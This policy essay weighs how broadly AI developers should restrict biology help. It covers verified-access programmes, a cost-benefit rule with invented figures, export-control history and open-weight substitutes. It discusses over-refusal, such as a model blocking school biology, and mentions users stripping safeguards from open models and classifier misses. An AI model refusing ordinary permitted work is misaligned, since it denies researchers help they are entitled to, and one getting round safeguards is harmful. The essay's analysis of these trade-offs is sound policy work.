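Leaving human review to the customer can help catch some insiders who misuse their access, because an employer knows what its staff are supposed to be working on and can recognise a question that does not fit. But the employer may be reluctant to report one of its own scientists. If the whole organisation is a front, its review is worthless, and the automated checks would be the main protection.

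Even when monitoring detects worrying use, it may not reveal the user's motive. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times report, says that Anthropic blocked several scientists who had used Claude for research that could have helped someone make a biological weapon. The company could not establish whether they had criminal aims, and some or all of them may have been doing ordinary science.

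Impostors are easier to catch. A check on whether his laboratory existed would have exposed Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria in 1995. Today's equivalent might steal a verified scientist's account instead. Suppose that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets into at least one is:

- With 100 accounts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%
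- With 5,000 accounts: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

The rate is invented, and the risk that a stolen account leads to a weapon is far smaller than these percentages, because most thieves want money or free computing. Physical security keys would lower the risk further. But the calculation shows that security and fairness conflict, because each independent researcher or small laboratory that a developer admits adds another account to protect, often one without a security department.

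### When verification justifies a wider restriction

Verification can justify a wider public restriction when the restricted subject would give anonymous users real help in causing harm and the people who need it can get verified without much trouble. Laboratory methods for altering influenza viruses are a good candidate. Nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the practical detail works in an institution with a biosafety office, so a developer can verify them. Restricting public access to these methods might be worthwhile once flu researchers can get verified access, even if it would otherwise hinder too much of their work.

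The argument fails where the restriction prevents little harm, as with the school biology that Fable 5 blocked at launch. Verification can make such a restriction less of a burden, but it can't make it prevent more harm.

Anthropic restricted research biology in June and admitted the first life scientists to its access programme later, so at launch the restriction had to be justified despite the full burden it placed on researchers. Fear of serious misuse may have been reason enough, but a promise of future access was not. Even now, the programme can justify the public restriction only to the extent that it admits the people the restriction blocks.

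Verification may also make an overly broad restriction last longer. Scientists at large companies and famous universities are best placed to complain about over-blocking, and they are likely to get access first. Once they have it, the developer hears less about the public version's mistakes, because the users still blocked are students, independent researchers and small laboratories abroad. To find out whether the public restriction is still too broad, the developer has to keep testing it with the questions these users ask.

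## Calculating how far a restriction should reach

To find out whether a public restriction is too broad, a developer has to weigh the harm it prevents against the help it withholds. One simple rule is to restrict a subject when:

malicious requests × added chance of success × share really stopped × harm > legitimate requests blocked × value lost per blocked request

The left side estimates the harm that the restriction prevents in a year, and the right side estimates what it costs.

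- Malicious requests: the number of people or groups who would ask about the subject that year in order to cause mass harm. All the questions behind one plot count as one request, since fifty questions don't give an attacker fifty chances of success.
- Added chance of success: the uplift from an answer, measured against a library and a search engine.
- Share really stopped: the fraction of that uplift that the block prevents, allowing for requests that the classifier misses and attackers who get the same help from another model.
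- Harm: the damage from one successful attack.
- Legitimate requests blocked: the harmless questions that the restriction would catch in the same year.
- Value lost per blocked request: the difference between the answer the user wanted and the next best thing, such as an answer from the fallback model.

Other AI models should enter the calculation only once. A developer that measures uplift against a rival model, as Reflection did for Beam, has already allowed for that substitute and shouldn't subtract it again from the share stopped.

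### Three subjects at different distances from the core

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Making a dangerous flu strain more transmissible | Laboratory methods for altering flu viruses | How flu vaccines work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Added chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Share really stopped | 50% | 20% | 10% |
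| Harm | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| **Harm prevented** | **$500 million** | **$4 million** | **$10,000** |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 2,000 | 300,000 | 20 million |
| Value lost per blocked request | $50 | $10 | $0.50 |
| **Value lost** | **$100,000** | **$3 million** | **$10 million** |

For the laboratory methods, the left side is 20 × 0.000001 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $4 million, which is more than the right side, 300,000 × $10 = $3 million. The rule therefore supports restricting the first two subjects and leaving vaccines open.

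Restricting help with transmissibility would be worthwhile even if the estimate of harm prevented were thousands of times too high, and blocking questions about vaccines would be a mistake unless the estimate were more than 1,000 times too low. But fairly small changes to the estimates would reverse the answer for the laboratory methods.

| Change in the assumptions for laboratory methods | Harm prevented | Value lost | Answer |
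|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $3 million | Restrict |
| Another model offers similar help, so the share stopped falls to 5% | $1 million | $3 million | Leave open |
| Each blocked request costs $20 | $4 million | $6 million | Leave open |
| The added chance is 1 in 5 million | $0.8 million | $3 million | Leave open |
| The added chance is 1 in 5 million, but verified access spares 90% of legitimate requests | $0.8 million | $0.3 million | Restrict |

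No experiment can distinguish an added chance of one in a million from one in five million. Even Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Developers therefore have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the added chance, and in the middle of the range the result depends on that estimate. They can measure the number of blocked requests and the quality of the fallback's answers much more accurately.

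*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) contains the closest published version of this rule, which multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more a restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. A product above 1 favours the restriction, and for the laboratory methods it would be 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3.

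Anderljung and Hazell also explain why restricting a capability is often poorly targeted. The developer acts long before any harm occurs and cannot see what the user will do with an answer, while the police step in later and have many more facts. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to limit harm or punish it afterwards where that is enough. They would restrict a capability only where it isn't enough, the harm is large, and a targeted method exists. A pandemic meets the first two conditions, since punishing the person who started it would not bring it under control. The dispute about related knowledge is mostly about whether a targeted method exists.

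### Scarce steps and alternative routes

The example judges each subject as though nothing else were restricted, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a dangerous task has three steps, that an attacker must complete all of them, and that success at one doesn't affect the others. These figures are also invented:

- Step A: 90% chance of success without a model, 95% with one
- Step B: 5% without a model, 50% with one
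- Step C: 80% without a model, 90% with one

The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the three.

| Steps the developer restricts | Calculation | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 | 42.8% |
| A and C | 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 36.0% |
| B | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 4.3% |
| All three | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 3.6% |

Restricting step B alone removes about 98% of the uplift. Also restricting A and C lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point, so the model can discuss those subjects with almost no added risk. A developer that assessed A or C without considering the restriction on B would overestimate the benefit of restricting it.

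The bottleneck may not be information. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers used a drug-discovery program to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on an old laptop. Someone would still have to make one of the molecules to cause harm, and Anderljung and Hazell think checks on chemical suppliers probably matter more here than restrictions on the software. The export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise focus more on the chemicals and their ingredients than on information about their toxicity.

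When an attacker has alternative routes, a developer who judges each restriction separately can underestimate its value. Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, one with a 40% chance of success and the other with 38%. Blocking only the better method lowers the attacker's chance by two percentage points, and blocking only the other doesn't lower it at all. Neither restriction looks worthwhile by itself, but blocking both methods might reduce the chance to almost zero.

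*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies report, drew a similar distinction in export control. Controls on advanced weapons technology had a single main target, the Soviet Union, and few countries could supply the goods. The technology for chemical weapons was simpler and much more widely available, so the report warned that the same kind of control might be ineffective and unreasonably burdensome.

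A developer needs to map all the steps of a dangerous task before it can decide whether to restrict any one subject. Such a map is hard to make and unsafe to publish. The step an attacker needs help with also varies between attackers, and changes as models improve and laboratory services become cheaper. A novice may be unable to grow a virus, while a trained microbiologist lacks only specialist advice. If the developer restricts only one step, a single classifier failure removes the only barrier, so there is reason to restrict a second step even when it looks redundant in the calculation.

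Mapping which related knowledge to restrict takes continuing work. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, including "keystone" equipment that other countries lacked and that would significantly advance their weapons. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) reports that government auditors found in 2013 that the department had stopped updating the list and that licensing officials weren't using it for its original purpose.

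### Foreign availability in export law

Buyers can also get around a restriction by using another company's product. If a foreign buyer can get an equally good machine elsewhere, an American ban loses the American seller a sale but barely hinders the buyer. Until the 1970s, American law let officials control an item even if it was available abroad. In 1977 the U.S. Congress told the president not to impose national security controls on goods that foreign suppliers offered without restriction, in significant quantities and at comparable quality. The president could override this with adequate evidence that lifting the control would damage national security, but then had to negotiate with the supplying governments to end that supply.

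Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (1988), in *Export Controls*, examined how the Commerce Department applied the rule. An item counted as available from abroad if it met four conditions:

1. The foreign product was of comparable quality.
2. The Soviet bloc could actually obtain it.
3. It did not come from the United States.
4. There was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs.

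If the president overrode a finding, the negotiations could last up to 18 months. If they failed, the department could no longer require a licence.

The department's record was poor. By July 1987 it had begun 35 assessments and completed nine. Two led it to lift controls, on saws for cutting semiconductor wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three cases it concluded that the existing rules had never required a licence, and in four it found no adequate foreign source. The completed cases took 16 months on average, although the law provided for 90 days. For the wafer saws, getting America's allies to agree to sales to the Soviet bloc took another eight months.

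Evidence about foreign products was hard to collect, and the Commerce Department was reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department disputed. Commerce officials told the auditors that the Defense Department often contested findings that an item was available abroad but had never contested the opposite finding. Congress intended its 1985 amendments to reduce the number of controlled products, but GAO (1987) testified that they had not done so and that few companies had asked for an assessment.

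Governments also kept some controls that failed the foreign availability test. GAO reported in 1989 that chemicals and biological agents commonly used in weapons were widely available abroad, and described the value of one American control on them as symbolic. Such a control may help persuade other countries to adopt their own, but it shouldn't be counted as stopping anyone who can buy elsewhere. A 1996 presidential order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, exempted encryption from the test because reviewing foreign availability in public could have revealed classified information.

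A later case shows that the rule can work. In July 2014 an industry association told BIS that China could already get comparable semiconductor-etching equipment from its own manufacturers. Officials visited a Chinese producer and a factory that used its machines, and in under seven months they concluded that the control was ineffective (Federal Register, 2015). BIS proposed removing the equipment from the international control list and, in May 2015, made exports to civilian users easier. Its regulations still contain the test. The 2018 export control law also states that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

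### Open-weight models as substitutes

For a developer, the equivalent of the foreign supplier is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. People can copy the weights without limit, so quantity is no obstacle. Users can also remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have tried to make open models resistant to such changes, but that it is still unclear how well this works in practice. The main question is therefore whether the open model's quality is comparable.

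Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

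These figures may understate the open models' lag. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. None of these estimates measures practical help with a biological weapon.

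Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest open-weight model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the prompts that a public model should refuse. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, although it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. The tests used different prompts, but in both, a determined user would have got most of what they asked for.

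DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in BioTIER, alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Consulting five more models produced answers to only nine more. SecureBio concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

That conclusion is right about help that open models can already give, but it is too strong for the newest closed models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was released in 2025, and its answers may be much less useful than those of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considers to provide significant uplift. Under the export test, an older and weaker product doesn't count as comparable.

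If open models catch up within four to ten months, a restriction on a new ability delays access to it by roughly that long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the equivalent gap in cybersecurity as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models. That time is probably less useful in biology, because a company can repair a software flaw in days, while building vaccine factories or changing how DNA suppliers check their customers takes years.

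The test also gives developers a reason to reopen subjects. When an open model becomes about as helpful as the restricted one on laboratory methods, the restriction prevents a smaller share of misuse, and the answer in the worked example changes from restricting the subject to allowing it. The developer can then restrict only the help that its newest model alone can give.

However, every developer can use the same argument. If each one leaves a subject open because the others do, attackers get help that the companies could have denied them by acting together. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt a common minimum. Export law dealt with this problem through negotiation with the other suppliers, and there are some signs that AI suppliers might cooperate. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing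 the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability and at first gave access only to selected security partners. But the planned delay was only two weeks, and it concerned cybersecurity.

### The case for a wide boundary until a precise one exists

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked is the clearest example of a precautionary restriction. The argument for it has four premises:

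1. Misuse of a capable model in biology could be catastrophic.
2. Nobody knows exactly which related subjects would help an attacker.
3. A developer can lift a mistaken block but cannot take back a dangerous answer.
4. The developer will narrow the block once it can draw the boundary precisely.

Uncertainty strengthens this argument. Suppose experts think that the added chance of success from laboratory methods is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. The middle estimate gives $4 million of harm prevented, while the average of the three, about 3.7 in a million, gives almost $15 million. The highest estimate accounts for most of the average, so a developer that used only the middle one would understate the risk.

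But the same reasoning can justify almost any restriction. If someone claims a 1% chance that explaining how vaccines work helps an attacker as much as the core does, the average added chance rises to at least one in a million, and blocking the subject breaks even at a cost of $10 million. Nothing supports the 1%, but it is hard to refute. A precautionary restriction therefore needs some evidence that the subject could give serious help, such as expert tests in which a model solved problems that would stop a trained biologist. Such evidence exists for research virology but not for school biology.

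Lifting a mistaken block does not undo the harm it has already caused. If a developer restores a researcher's access in August, a patient who needed a treatment in July has still lost a month.

The promise to narrow the block later is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic quickly narrowed its block for everyday biology but not for research, and the broad satellite controls took about 15 years to undo. The foreign availability programme, which was meant to remove pointless controls, had removed only two after several years.

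A small chance that a temporary restriction becomes permanent can account for most of its expected cost. The restriction on laboratory methods costs $3 million a year, or $1.5 million if it lasts six months. If there is a 20% chance that it lasts 15 years instead, the expected cost is 0.8 × $1.5 million + 0.2 × $45 million = $10.2 million, almost seven times as much. A longer restriction also prevents more harm, but the yearly benefit shrinks as open models catch up.

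An expiry date is the obvious remedy. Under the 1979 act, foreign policy controls had to be renewed every year, and Fergusson and colleagues explain that the government had to report to Congress on how they would serve their purpose. GAO nevertheless found in 1990 that these controls were harder to remove than national security controls. Renewal can become routine if the same officials write the justification each year. Bills before Congress in 1988 would have gone further, dropping the licence requirement automatically if the department missed its deadline for deciding whether an item was available abroad. A developer could similarly reopen subjects in the safety margin on a fixed date unless new test results justify keeping them blocked.

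### The case for restricting only a narrow core

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Only a tiny fraction of biology could contribute directly to a catastrophe.
2. Nearly everyone who asks about the rest has a good reason, so wide restrictions cost a lot.
3. Wide restrictions stop few attackers, who can get the same help elsewhere.
4. They slow research on vaccines, treatments and the detection of outbreaks.

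Marshall and colleagues accept much of this, and point out that very few of the tens of millions of biomedical papers deal with matters such as obtaining or enhancing dangerous pathogens. But we can infer little from that fraction about how an attacker would use the other papers, because a small dangerous task may depend on a common laboratory method. Their scheme allows for this by surrounding the core with a wider band that is closed to anonymous users.

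A wide restriction harms some users more than others, since a fallback that serves a student well may be useless to a protein designer. Multiplying the number of blocked requests by the average harm per request ignores this difference, so a developer should estimate the harm separately for each group of users.

The claim that wide restrictions stop little is strongest where good substitutes exist. It applies to most related knowledge that older models already explain well, but much less to abilities that first appeared in the latest closed model. The claim gets stronger each time a capable open model is released, so a boundary justified in June may not be justified in December.

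Defensive research affects both sides of the rule, because slowing it can increase the harm that a restriction is meant to prevent. Suppose that natural pandemics cause $1 trillion of expected damage over some period, and that a year of blocked virology questions raises this by one millionth. The yearly cost of restricting laboratory methods then rises by $1 million to $4 million, which equals the benefit. Nobody has measured the real effect, which could be much larger or close to zero. Giving verified users prompt access would remove much of this cost.

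The two positions agree on the easy cases, since hardly anyone wants a public model to help enhance a pandemic virus or to refuse questions about school biology. They disagree about research methods, where the result of the calculation depends on how long the restriction will last and on how much the model's help would raise the chance of successful misuse, which nobody can measure.

### Who bears the costs

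The rule adds up harms and benefits regardless of who is affected. A pandemic would kill people all over the world, including many who have never used an AI model and had no say in how its developer set the boundary. A restriction mainly burdens biologists, their students and the patients who would benefit from their work.

A developer may restrict more because it fears blame, but less because it wants to keep customers. Neither motive reflects the full harm, because most of the damage from a pandemic or a delayed drug would fall on others. Anderljung and Hazell point out that academics who cannot use the best models are less able to examine those models' limits and effects on society, which is another loss a company may ignore.

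Restrictions protect everyone, but the burden falls on relatively few researchers, so it would be fair for developers to spend money on reducing it. Faster verification, free access for small laboratories, and a better fallback model would help.
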